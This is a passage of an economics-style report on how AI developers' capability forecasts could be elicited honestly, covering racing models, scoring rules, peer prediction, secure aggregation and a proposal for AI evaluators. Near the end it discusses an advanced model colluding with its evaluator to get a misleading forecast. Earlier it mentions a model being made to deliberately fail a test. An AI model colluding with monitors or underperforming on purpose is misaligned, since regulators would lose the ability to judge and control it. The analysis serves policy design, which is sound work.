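An example with invented numbers shows how the limit rises with the chance of disaster. Suppose a year of racing multiplies a firm's profits by 2.7, a year of racing by its rival cuts them by 45%, and the firm values next year's profits at 55% of this year's. Suppose also that safety research advances at half the racing speed, and that the yearly chance of disaster is the same at any point beyond the safety threshold. If that chance is 26%, the paper's formula puts the limit at about 11 months. At 33% the limit is 2.3 years, and below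 18% the firms can't sustain pacing at all. The chance has to be this high for pacing to work partly because the firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to others.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. The evaluator would observe past progress. A forecast could give earlier warning, but a firm that planned to break away would have a strong incentive to forecast slow progress.

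Faster information does not always help. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop developing but can't restart, and each learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both firms may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to notice its stop in time. But each firm would prefer to stop second, and one that is unsure whether its rival would ever stop has more reason to wait for proof when news arrives faster. At intermediate levels of trust, shortening the delay somewhat can therefore eliminate an outcome in which both firms would have stopped at once, and shortening it further restores that outcome.

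### When developers would exaggerate or understate

The information in all of these models is honest, but the models can also be used to work out which lies would benefit a developer. If e is 0.5 in the 2013 model and the two developers have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6, then with truthful public information the leader keeps a safety level of 0.8 and wins, so the risk of disaster is 20%.

If the leader claims a capability of 1.1 and the laggard believes it, the laggard sees no point in reducing safety to catch up. It chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the leader can then win with a level of 0.9. The leader gains from the exaggeration, and the risk falls to 10%.

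The laggard does better by understating its capability. If it claims 0.4, the leader feels secure and chooses full safety, which reduces the leader's score to zero. The laggard can then win with a safety level just under 0.6. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to almost 0.6, and the risk doubles from 20% to about 40%. As in the duopoly example, neither lie would work for long.

In this calculation a rival can respond only by changing its safety level. If the rival can also hire more people or buy more computing power, a leader may prefer to look weak. A developer's best lie depends on how it expects rivals to respond, and it can guess wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give way. Instead, the United States sped up its own missile programme. By 1961 it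 had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, expected a hostile reaction and hid its nuclear weapons programme. It had built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

The same reasoning applies to recipients outside the race:

| Recipient | Likely response to a forecast of strong progress | What the developer gains from |
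|---|---|---|
| A rival that would give up | Slows down or leaves the field | Exaggerating |
| A rival that could catch up | Speeds up or cuts safety | Understating |
| Investors | Provide more money | Exaggerating |
| A regulator that might intervene | Demands more safeguards or a pause | Understating |

A single developer can face several of these pressures at once. If it believes its next AI model has a 70% chance of passing a cyber threshold, it might want to tell investors 90% and a regulator 40%. It could try to do both if it reported to each confidentially. If everyone sees the same number, it has to choose whether to overstate or understate the chance, and it will probably choose based on where it has more at stake.

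A developer may understate its capability forecasts to a regulator. But if a government gives contracts or computing power to whichever developer seems to be ahead, the developer has reason to exaggerate to the government as well.

### Telling a government and telling rivals

The effect of sharing forecasts through an intermediary depends on who receives them. A government is not a competitor in the race models, so giving it a forecast does not by itself change how much safety any developer gives up. Each developer still knows only its own capabilities. Sharing forecasts with rivals turns them into public information, which raises the risk in a close and decisive race. Sharing them with rivals may lower the risk if luck matters more, or if developers are trying to pace their development and need to know that nobody has pulled ahead.

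A government can reveal a company's forecast to its rivals without meaning to. If it reads a forecast of 90% and openly orders extra tests for that company, rivals can guess why. To prevent this, the government would have to act quietly or apply the same measures to every developer. It would then lose some of the benefit of having individual forecasts.

A government may also need these forecasts less than it seems. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a single firm that knows at least as much as the regulator about whether a technology is dangerous. The firm cares less than society about the harm, or gains more from success. In each period, the regulator uses only its own information to cap how far the firm can scale up the technology. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as it learns more.

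The firm never has to report anything. If it has learned nothing extra, the cap already gives the best result the regulator could have achieved. If it has learned something alarming, it may choose to go slower than the cap. Since the firm is more eager to go ahead than society is, society also benefits when the firm holds back. The paper proves that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee. Other policies can match this guarantee, but the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

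This result weakens the case for asking developers for beliefs that nobody can check, but not the case for giving regulators test results, which would let them set a better cap. The result depends on the developer having no rivals. A developer with rivals might find alarming evidence and still go as fast as the cap allowed, for fear of losing its lead. The regulator could then no longer rely on the developer to act on its private knowledge, so an honest forecast would again be useful.

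## Paying developers for accurate forecasts

An intermediary could try to get honest forecasts by paying for accuracy. It would record each developer's probability, wait for the outcome, and pay more the closer the forecast was. Meteorologists developed formulas for such payments in the 1950s, but the payments are rare outside laboratories, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

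### How the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score of a forecast is its squared error. If a developer reports a probability r, the error is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. A developer that really believes the chance is p therefore expects an error of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends on how unsure the developer is, not on what it reports. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if the developer reports what it believes. In the cyber example, a developer that believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 40%.

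Suppose the intermediary pays K × (1 − error), where K is the payment for a perfect forecast. If K is $1 million, a developer whose true forecast is 70% expects $790,000 for reporting 70% and $700,000 for reporting 40%. A small lie costs the developer very little, because the expected loss grows with the square of the gap between its reported and true forecasts. If it reports 65%, it expects $787,500, only $2,500 less than for reporting 70%.

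The payment also gives the developer a reason to find out more. Suppose a trial run has a two-thirds chance of raising its estimate to 95% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 20%. The trial would cut the developer's expected error from 0.21 to 0.085, which is worth $125,000. Even a modest payment might therefore persuade a developer to forecast carefully when it would otherwise not have asked its staff.

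### Adding an outside stake

Now suppose that a higher forecast brings more scrutiny, which costs the developer B × r. The developer's expected gain is

K × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] − B × r

This is highest at r = p − B/(2K), or at zero if that is negative. So the developer lowers its forecast by B/(2K), whatever it believes, but never below zero.

If B is $50 million and the developer believes the probability is 70%, limiting the distortion to 5 percentage points requires a K of $500 million, and the developer reports 65%. With a K of $50 million, it reports 20%. The dollar figures here and below are illustrative because nobody has measured B for a real developer.

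The intermediary could keep its net payments far below $500 million by charging a fixed fee in advance, which wouldn't change the developer's best report. With a fee of $350 million, every developer would at least break even on average, provided that silence brought no scrutiny. A developer that believed the event had a 70% chance of happening would gain about $44 million on average after the fee, enough to cover the $32.5 million cost of the scrutiny its report would bring. But it would be making a large bet, since before the cost of scrutiny it would gain $89 million if the event happened and lose $61 million if it didn't.

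Scrutiny may also begin abruptly at a threshold, for example if a forecast of 50% or more triggers a pause that costs the developer $50 million. A developer whose true forecast is 70% can avoid the pause by reporting just under 50%, which costs it 0.04 × K in accuracy payments. K would have to exceed $1.25 billion to make this misreporting unprofitable. Developers whose true forecasts are below 50% would report honestly, while those somewhat above 50% would all report nearly the same false number.

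| K | Report of a developer that believes 70%, if scrutiny costs $50 million × r | Beliefs that developers would report as just under 50%, if 50% triggers a $50 million pause |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 45% | Everything from 50% up |
| $250 million | 60% | 50% to 95% |
| $500 million | 65% | 50% to 82% |
| $1.25 billion | 68% | 50% to 70% |
| $5 billion | 69.5% | 50% to 60% |

Cancelling the developer's stake in the decision would cost less than outweighing it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster's relative owns the hall, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier shows that the forecaster will be honest if the mayor sets the payment with a proper scoring rule and subtracts whatever the forecaster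 gains from the decision. In the pause example, the regulator could pay the developer $50 million whenever its forecast triggered a pause. Any positive K would then be enough for honesty.

The regulator would need to know how much a pause costs, and the developer would have strong reason to overstate it. If the compensation were too high, developers with estimates just below 50% would exaggerate the danger to collect it. If it were $5 million too low and K were $500 million, developers with estimates of 50% to 60% would still report just under 50%. Boutilier points out that errors close to the threshold do limited harm, because the decision-maker is then nearly indifferent between the two choices. This helps if the regulator has set the threshold where pausing and continuing are about equally good.

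Developers must also want to take part. A developer that expects no pause if it stays silent will give a forecast only if payment makes up for the risk of being paused. Boutilier advises decision-makers to consult experts whose interests match their own, whose stakes are small, or whom they can compel to answer. He also finds that keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation to lie but does not remove it.

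### When the stake is uncertain

If the intermediary knows B, it can correct for the distortion by reading a report of 65% as 70%. This works less well when the intermediary has only a rough idea of the developer's interests.

Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, model a prediction market in which a scoring rule determines the traders' payments, and one trader also gains if the final forecast is high. In their example, a vaccine maker trades in a market whose forecast guides a health agency's purchases of flu vaccines. If everyone knows about the outside gain, an honest trader can sometimes prove its honesty with a report that would be too expensive for a liar to copy.

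Their reasoning also applies to a single developer paid by the Brier score. Suppose the developer believes the probability is either 40% or 70%, K is $100 million, and it gains $16 million by avoiding scrutiny if the intermediary concludes that it believes 40%. If it believed 70%, reporting 40% would lose it only $9 million in accuracy payments, so it would lie. Reporting 30% would lose it $16 million, which would cancel the gain. A developer that believes 40% can therefore report 30%, at a cost of $1 million, and the intermediary can take this to mean 40%.

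But suppose it is uncertain whether the developer has an outside stake. A developer with no stake that believes the probability is 40% reports 40%. A developer that has a stake and believes it is 70% can make the same report, losing $9 million to gain $16 million. Chen and colleagues prove that honest and dishonest reports in their market can't be fully told apart if the stake is large enough and its existence is uncertain. Even when everyone knows about the stake, the market also has equilibria in which the trader reveals little or nothing.

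AI developers are probably in the uncertain case, since outsiders may not know whether a company gains more from understating its forecast or exaggerating it, let alone how much.

Other traders can sometimes correct a distorted price. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which half the traders received a bonus for higher prices. These traders tried to push prices up, but the others sold to them and prices stayed accurate. This protection depends on traders who know enough to bet against the manipulator, and few people outside a frontier developer know much about its next model.

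### Contests between developers

An intermediary could offer one large prize for the most accurate forecast instead of paying every developer. A single prize would attract more attention and require fewer payments, but it can reward dishonesty even if the developers have no outside stake.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it reports 95% instead, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found more generally that forecasters who want to beat each other should exaggerate towards zero or one. Witkowski and colleagues also quote the winner of a 2017 contest to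 predict college basketball results, who said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games.

Their remedy is a lottery. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of the prize, and the organiser raises or lowers that chance according to how the forecaster's score compares with the average of the others. With n forecasters who each receive a score between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is

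1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

In the two-forecaster example, with 1 minus the squared error as the score, the forecaster that believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if it reports 95%. Honest reporting is again best, but by a small margin. A prize of V gives each forecaster the same incentive as an individual payment with K = V/n. The prize would therefore have to be $2.5 billion to hold five developers to a distortion of 0.05 when B is $50 million.

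Contests also discourage forecasters from explaining their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, note that anyone who shares evidence in a contest helps their competitors, and suggest that this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, have no comments. Forecasters can also gain by misleading others. In 2017, an obscure organisation published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator, and the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The motive may have been mischief more than profit, and Sempere and Lawsen don't consider false information an urgent problem while contests are small. It could become more urgent in a contest between AI companies with large prizes. An intermediary that wanted the reasons behind each forecast would have to promise not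 to show them to the other contestants.

Ranking developers by average score also rewards them for avoiding uncertain questions if they can choose which to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average error of 0.16 makes its record worse, on average, by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if it knows that probability exactly. A developer could protect its record by answering only easy questions and skipping the one about cyber attacks. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to choose the questions and require an answer to each.

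### Forecasts that developers can make come true

Researchers in this field commonly assume that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. An AI developer often can influence the event, because it decides when training ends, when to release a model and how hard to work on a particular skill.

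Suppose the developer believes its model has a 70% chance of passing the cyber threshold within twelve months, and K is $500 million. The developer earns $395 million on average if it forecasts honestly. If it instead reports 0% and finishes the model a month after the deadline, it earns the full $500 million, a gain of $105 million before counting any scrutiny it avoids. A larger K increases the gain from controlling the outcome, so the high payments needed to offset a large outside stake make this problem worse.

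A delay might be good for safety, and a forecast of 0% would then be accurate. But the developer could also let the model deliberately fail the test, or could have almost finished the model when the deadline passed. In either case, the intermediary would pay in full for a forecast that gave it no warning. The developer could also report 100% and train the model specifically to pass, and the payment would then help bring about a dangerous capability.

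*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) mentions the same danger in a company's internal market on whether a product will be released, where a trader could profit from sabotage. The paper identifies scoring rules that never reward harmful acts, but these can be expensive. In the worst case, the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasters.

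The forecaster may also influence the event through whoever reads the forecast. Suppose a regulator asks for the chance of a serious incident with and without a ban on a model. If the ban makes an incident impossible, a forecaster paid for accuracy has an incentive to steer the regulator toward it, because a forecast of 0% would then be certain to be right. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson) shows that several forecasters competing for a fixed total reward have no such incentive. This removes only the incentive that the accuracy payment creates, so a developer whose product would be banned still has a reason to oppose the ban.

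The intermediary could ask whether any developer's model will pass the threshold, with an outside evaluator running the test. A single company could then no longer guarantee a "no" by holding back its own model, though it might still be able to guarantee a "yes".

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Many of the most important forecasts can't earn a payment soon. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year values a payment due in five years at only 62% of its face value. K would have to rise from $500 million to about $805 million to have the same effect, because the company would still face the scrutiny immediately. Some outcomes may never be known, such as what would have happened if a model had gone without safeguards.

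One response is to score forecasters against each other. Simply paying them to agree would lead a forecaster with unusual evidence to hide it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction, which avoids this problem. Their paper is about product reviews, but its numerical example also fits two developers.

Suppose a new training method is equally likely to be strong or weak. A developer's private trial looks good 85% of the time if the method is strong and 45% of the time if it is weak. Developer A's trial looks bad, but A still thinks there is a 54% chance that B's trial looked good. If the intermediary paid developers for matching reports, A would claim that its trial looked good.

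With peer prediction, the intermediary uses A's report to calculate the probability that B will report a good result. The probability is 71% if A reports "good" and 54% if A reports "bad". The intermediary then scores that probability against B's report using a logarithmic rule, under which scores closer to zero are better. If A's result is bad, A expects a score of −0.69 for reporting "bad" and −0.75 for reporting "good". A therefore does better by telling the truth, provided B does too.

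That condition is a serious weakness when there are only a few rivals. If both developers are honest, each scores −0.63 on average. If they agree always to say "good", each scores −0.34, so the scoring pays them more for giving no information. If they agree always to say "bad", each scores −0.77. Once each expects the other to say "bad", neither can raise its own score by switching to the truth. If a point is worth $10 million, each loses about $1.35 million compared with honesty, and would accept that loss if playing down the new method spared it scrutiny that would cost more. The intermediary could not catch them, because it has no outcome to check their reports against.

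*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others expect, so someone with a minority view can do well by stating it.

With five developers, each answer moves the total by 20 percentage points, so a small group can manipulate the result. Suppose four developers believe that a dangerous capability is likely within five years and one does not. On average, the five predict that 30% of the answers will be "no". If all of them answer honestly, only 20% say "no", so the method rewards "yes". But if two of the four agree to say "no", the share rises to 60%, twice what the group predicted. The two that lied then score high, and the two that still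 say "yes" score low.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler approach in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They split skilled forecasters into two groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In a randomised experiment on questions with known outcomes, these forecasters were as accurate as those under a normal scoring rule, and both did better than a control group with no accuracy incentive. The team then had highly accurate forecasters rank 13 US policies by their effect on Covid-19 deaths, a question nobody could settle directly.

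Karger and colleagues admit that the method is "not knave-proof". Forecasters can all give the same careless answer and still collect the reward, though this becomes harder if they know that at least one of them will always make an honest effort. The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues would use large teams to deal with this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

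Reciprocal scoring doesn't work for secrets. If a developer believes 70% because of its own unpublished results but expects its rivals to say 40%, it scores best by reporting 40%. The method would therefore remove the private information that makes a developer's forecast worth having. It is better suited to a panel of outside experts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions of this kind. A company could also try it on two teams of its own staff with access to the same results, but both teams would still work for the same managers.

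### Paying staff instead of the company

A bonus that would mean little to a company can matter to an engineer, who also has less to lose from a high forecast. Suppose an engineer owns 0.01% of the company and cares only about the value of those shares. If scrutiny costs the company $50 million × r, the engineer's share of that cost is $5,000 × r. Keeping the distortion to 0.05 then requires a K of $50,000, one ten-thousandth of what the company would need.

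Engineers also care about their jobs, and a $50,000 payment would not make up for being fired. A company with $50 million at stake might tell them what to report, choose compliant forecasters or refuse to let them take part. The intermediary would need the company's permission to ask engineers for forecasts, and would have to keep individual answers secret from managers. Engineers may also know less than the company as a whole, since someone who has seen the training results may not know when the managers plan to release the model.

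Employees can have a personal stake in how a company uses their forecasts. Chen and colleagues describe a market at GE Energy in 2005 and 2006, in which staff traded on new technology ideas and the highest-priced ideas received research funding. Anyone who wanted to work on a particular idea had a reason to push up its price. Other companies have run internal prediction markets on questions such as when a product will be ready.

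Public markets would let people bet on AI without asking the companies for anything. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) propose in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that AI developers, large technology companies and charitable donors pay to establish such markets. They focus mainly on jobs and wages, but they also want contracts on AI capabilities, such as scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. They consider current questions, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June, too coarse.

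Fradkin and colleagues propose that sponsors mainly pay people to keep offers to buy and sell in the market, so that others can trade easily. Traders would risk their own money on the outcome, so they would have a reason to gather information. Long contracts are harder to fill because traders could earn interest elsewhere while they wait. Fradkin and colleagues don't know how much sponsorship would be enough.

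Fradkin and colleagues set four tests for a workable contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, the data must keep appearing in the same form, nobody should be able to manipulate the result cheaply, and enough people must want to trade. A contract on whether one company's next model passes a private cyber test would do badly on these tests because the company would control both the model and the release of the result. Fradkin and colleagues also warn against relying on a single company's voluntary disclosures. A contract on the best publicly verified score from any company would do better.

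The price in a public market is also visible to everyone, including rivals. An employee who trades on secret results makes the price more accurate, but may also reveal to competitors that a strong model is coming. An intermediary that wanted to keep forecasts confidential would need a closed market, which might have too few informed traders to correct one another's errors.

### Who would pay

Existing prizes are tiny compared with the stakes in the examples above. A Metaculus employee, commenting on the proposal by Fradkin and colleagues, says the forecasting platform's tournament on job automation has a prize pool of $35,000, with $30,000 of it for accuracy. Even if one developer's K were the whole $30,000, the distortion would stay within 0.05 only if B were at most $3,000.

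Developers could fund the payments themselves. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, designed a rule that compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others. Forecasters that do worse than average pay those that do better. Each forecaster can influence only its own score, so it still has an incentive to be honest. But developers as a group can't profit from these payments, and they would still face scrutiny. A developer that thought its forecasts would be worse than its rivals' would expect to lose money, and would probably leave unless the law required it to stay.

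Governments have the money and would benefit from early warnings, though they might find it hard to justify large payments to companies they regulate. If a government can require developers to report, it needs payments only to encourage accuracy and can set a fee that keeps the average payment small. Donors could probably afford to pay individual engineers or sponsor a modest market, but they seem unlikely to underwrite bets of hundreds of millions of dollars with AI companies.

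### Where payment could work

Payment is most likely to work when a forecast is used only for preparation. Suppose a testing institute wants to know how many cyber specialists it will need next year, and a high forecast would cost the developer at most $100,000 in staff time. A K of $1 million would limit the distortion to 0.05. With a fee of $700,000, the institute would pay a developer that believed the probability was 70% about $87,500 on average.

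The smaller K also gives developers less reason to manipulate the outcome. A developer that believed the probability was 70% would gain about $280,000, including the value of avoiding scrutiny, by reporting 0% and deliberately missing the deadline. That gain is unlikely to justify delaying a frontier model. Easier forms of manipulation, such as making the model fail the test, would remain a concern, so the institute would need to run the test itself or ask about results across several companies. If the deadline were within a year, the developer would not wait long to be paid.

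These figures hold only if the developer trusts the institute to use the forecast for nothing else. If the developer thinks its forecast might reach a regulator that could order a pause, B could return to $50 million, and with a K of $1 million the developer would report 0%. Combining the forecasts of several developers could reduce B by making each report less decisive. Payment looks like a poor way to get an honest forecast when that forecast could trigger a pause on its own.

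## Arrangements that do not depend on payment

An intermediary with little money can still offer developers information they want about each other, and withhold it from developers that lie. It can also hide which developer made each forecast, study a developer's records instead of asking for its opinion, or promise that nobody will use a forecast against the developer that gave it.

### Access for honest contributors only

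Suppose the two firms in the oligopoly example repeatedly choose how much to produce. In each round, firm 1 draws a new cost of 0 or 2 and reports a cost to the intermediary, which passes the report to firm 2. The true cost becomes known at the end of the round, and if firm 1 lied, the intermediary permanently excludes it.

A high-cost firm 1 that claims a low cost earns 7.11 instead of 5.44, a gain of 1.67. After that, nobody passes on its reports, and it earns an average of 9.25 a round instead of 9.44, a loss of 0.19. The future losses are worth 0.19 × δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the firm's discount factor, the weight it gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. They outweigh the gain only if δ is at least about 0.90. If a round lasts a year, a company that discounts future money at 10% a year has a δ of 0.91, so it would only just stay honest.

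Firm 1 loses so little from exclusion because firm 2 has no secrets to share. A developer that also lost access to several rivals' forecasts would lose more. If it lost 1 a round from exclusion, a δ of 0.63 would be enough.

The calculation also holds only if costs change between rounds. If firm 1's cost were permanent, everyone would know it after one round, and firm 1 would lose nothing by being excluded. Capability forecasts probably fall somewhere between permanent and constantly changing, since a developer with a strong model this year is likely to have a strong one next year.

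A bigger difficulty is that a lie is rarely so easy to detect from forecasts. Suppose the intermediary excludes any developer that gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance if nine or more of them happen. If a developer reported 70% but correctly believed the chance was 90%, this rule would catch it only about 74% of the time. The rule would also exclude 15% of honest developers by chance.

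If the intermediary could judge each low-cost claim in the duopoly only this reliably, firm 1 would need a δ of about 0.99. An honest firm would eventually fail the test by chance, so membership would be worth less to it. If the test wrongly rejected more than about 17% of honest claims, even the most patient firm would lie. The intermediary would also have to wait for ten outcomes before judging any firm.

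*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) gives more reason for optimism. In its model, sufficiently patient firms can come close to fully disclosing their security information, even though a public monitor observes their behaviour imperfectly. But the monitor's observations must make it possible to tell one firm's concealment from another's, and the firms may need more patience than AI developers have.

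A short race weakens the threat further. If there is a 10% chance each round that the race will end, a firm with a δ of 0.95 behaves as if its δ were about 0.86, so it lies. Even a firm that cared about future profits as much as present ones would lose more than 1.67 only if the race lasted at least nine more rounds. If everyone knows which round is the last, firm 1 has no reason to be honest in it. Firm 1 then loses nothing by being excluded from that round, so it has no reason to be honest in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (2021) finds a similar pattern in another model, where the penalty needed to keep players truthful falls as the number of rounds rises.

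### Getting developers to join

Limiting access to contributors can also give firms a reason to join. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) models firms that choose how much to produce and each have an imperfect estimate of demand. A platform combines the estimates and shows the result only to firms that contributed. If there are only two firms, they would not join, but with three or more, a firm may stay because it would lose the combined estimate of all the others if it left.

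This works only if the firms' own estimates are fairly good. By Liu and Rahimian's formula, the variance of each firm's error can be at most about 0.47 times the variance of demand with three firms, and about 1.07 times with five. The limit never exceeds about 1.62 times, however many firms there are.

Firms may stay in such a pool even when they would all be better off if it had never started. With three firms and a ratio of 0.4, no firm gains by being the only one to leave, yet the part of each firm's profit that comes from adjusting to demand is about 9% lower than if nobody pooled. Firms that foresaw this would not start the pool themselves.

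Liu and Rahimian suggest that the platform should contribute information of its own. An AI intermediary might offer members a good forecast from outside experts. If that is not enough, the platform can add random noise to each firm's report, so that a firm helps its rivals less by joining. In Liu and Rahimian's model, firms always join if there is enough noise, but at the extreme they tell each other almost nothing and join only for the platform's own forecast. The model also assumes that members report honestly.

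### Averages

Suppose a developer that reports a probability r loses B × r from scrutiny and can earn up to K for accuracy. It then understates its forecast by B/(2K). If the intermediary publishes only the average of n reports, and scrutiny costs each developer B times that average, a change in one report moves the average by only 1/n of that change, so the understatement falls to B/(2Kn). With a B of $50 million and a K of $100 million, pooling five developers' reports reduces each one's understatement from 25 percentage points to 5.

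The improvement depends on developers acting separately. If all five agreed to understate, each would go back to 25 points, because each report lowers the scrutiny for everyone.

Developers may not need an agreement to underreport if a threshold is involved. Suppose an average forecast of 50% or more triggers a pause that costs each developer $50 million, and all five developers believe 70%. If four report honestly, the fifth can't prevent the pause, since even a report of 0% leaves the average at 56%, so it may as well be honest too. But if four report just under 50%, an honest report of 70% from the fifth raises the average to about 54% and triggers the pause. The fifth would earn $4 million more for accuracy but lose $50 million from the pause. Both outcomes are stable, and the developers are better off when they all underreport.

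A regulator also learns less from an average than from the individual forecasts. If one developer forecasts 90% and four forecast 10%, the average is 26%, and the regulator cannot see from it that one developer expects to pass the threshold soon.

### Keeping individual reports secret

Averaging doesn't always hide the individual reports. If there are only two contributors, each can work out the other's report by subtraction. If there are five, any four that share their reports with each other can work out the fifth. Changes in membership can also reveal a report. If four developers average 50% and the figure rises to 58% when a fifth joins, the newcomer must have reported 90%, assuming the others have not changed their forecasts.

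Developers may also not trust the intermediary with their reports. Secure multiparty computation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing their inputs to anyone. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed these methods for banks and other financial firms, which protect their own methods through secrecy more than patents.

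Their simplest method calculates a sum. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, forecast 70%, 40% and 10%. Each developer privately gives each of the others a random number between 0 and 3. It then takes its own forecast, adds the random numbers it received and subtracts those it gave away. If the result is outside the range from 0 to 3, it adds or subtracts 3 until the result is within it. It then publishes the result.

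| Developer | Secret forecast | Random numbers received | Random numbers given | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.1 + 0.3 | 1.4 + 2.1 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.4 + 2.9 | 1.1 + 2.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.1 + 2.3 | 0.3 + 2.9 | 1.3 |

The published numbers add up to 4.2. Subtracting 3 gives 1.2, the true sum of the forecasts, so the average is 40%. The random numbers cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. B and C publish the same number although their forecasts are very different, so nobody can learn anything from the published numbers beyond the sum. This holds if everyone follows the procedure and nobody colludes, and it is useful only with at least three parties.

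The cryptography can't verify that A believes the 70% it reports. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge this and would keep the usual inspections and penalties for false reports. They also argue that firms would have little reason to lie, because privacy removes the main motive for hiding information. That may be true of a developer that worries only about trade secrets, but not of one that expects a high average to bring stricter rules for the whole industry. Banks' reports are also easier to audit, because loans appear in their accounts, while a developer's belief about next year's model may not be recorded.

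Secrecy also makes it harder for an intermediary to pay for accuracy or exclude liars, because it needs to know how well each developer forecast. It could use the same kind of cryptography to calculate each developer's score, but the score on a single question reveals the forecast. If the event happened and the squared error was 0.09, for example, the forecast was 70%. The intermediary would have to release only averages over many questions, and collecting that many takes time.

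Adding random noise to the published average can keep it from revealing individual reports. Differential privacy, the usual standard, limits how much any one contributor's report can change the probability of each possible published result. If that limit is a factor of about 2.7, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when there are fifty contributors. With five contributors, the standard deviation is about 28 points, which would make the average nearly useless. Repeated publication weakens the protection, because rivals can average several noisy figures to get closer to the real one.

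*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) applies this standard to bets on future events. One intended use is for company staff, who may not want to anger managers by betting against their own team's success. In the paper's scheme, each forecaster still earns the highest average payment by reporting honestly, while random variation in the payments hides what each one reported. But more privacy makes a forecaster's payment depend less on its own report, which has the same effect as a smaller K. The paper also shows that a market open to continuous trading can't stay private as trades accumulate unless its operator risks unlimited losses.

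### Inspecting records instead of asking for forecasts

When forecasts are averaged or encrypted, the developer still decides what to report. Under Abaluck's June 2026 proposal, AI systems with read-only access to the developer's records would make the forecasts instead. A government agency or its contractor would build these systems on frontier AI models and run them. Each system would forecast what would happen if the developer's current and planned research continued, and a high enough probability of disaster would trigger a pause.

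An evaluator built on a competitor's model threatens trade secrets. In Abaluck's example, a copy of Anthropic's Claude reads all of OpenAI's code, and Anthropic might then be able to reconstruct that code. He would therefore run the evaluators in secure environments with no outbound network access. The evaluators would release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

Abaluck also worries that an advanced AI model might collude with the evaluator studying it, for example by offering the evaluator something in return for a misleading forecast. He would use evaluators of different origins without telling developers which ones. Any sign of communication between a model and an evaluator would trigger a harsh regulatory response.

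The evaluators would have to perform well against human forecasters before anyone relied on them. Some test questions would resolve fairly often, such as when a company will release its next main model, how an unreleased model will score on a benchmark, or how a release will affect a company's valuation. Others would be closer to the dangers, such as how well models solve laboratory problems in virology or persuade people to take costly actions. Abaluck would supplement the evaluators with less frequent forecasts from superforecasters until the evaluators match them. Success on these questions would be encouraging, but it would not prove that an evaluator can judge the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

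Abaluck thinks developers could run a pilot, but he does not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. Companies would bear only part of the harm that a catastrophe would do to society, so they have too little reason to prevent one. Competition makes this worse because a developer that volunteered alone could face pauses that its rivals would not. Under his plan, developers above a certain size or capability would have to keep auditable records, admit the evaluators, and get permission for any training run or release whose forecast risk exceeded a set level. Those that deliberately hid important information could face large fines, lose permission to train or release frontier models, and in some cases face criminal charges.

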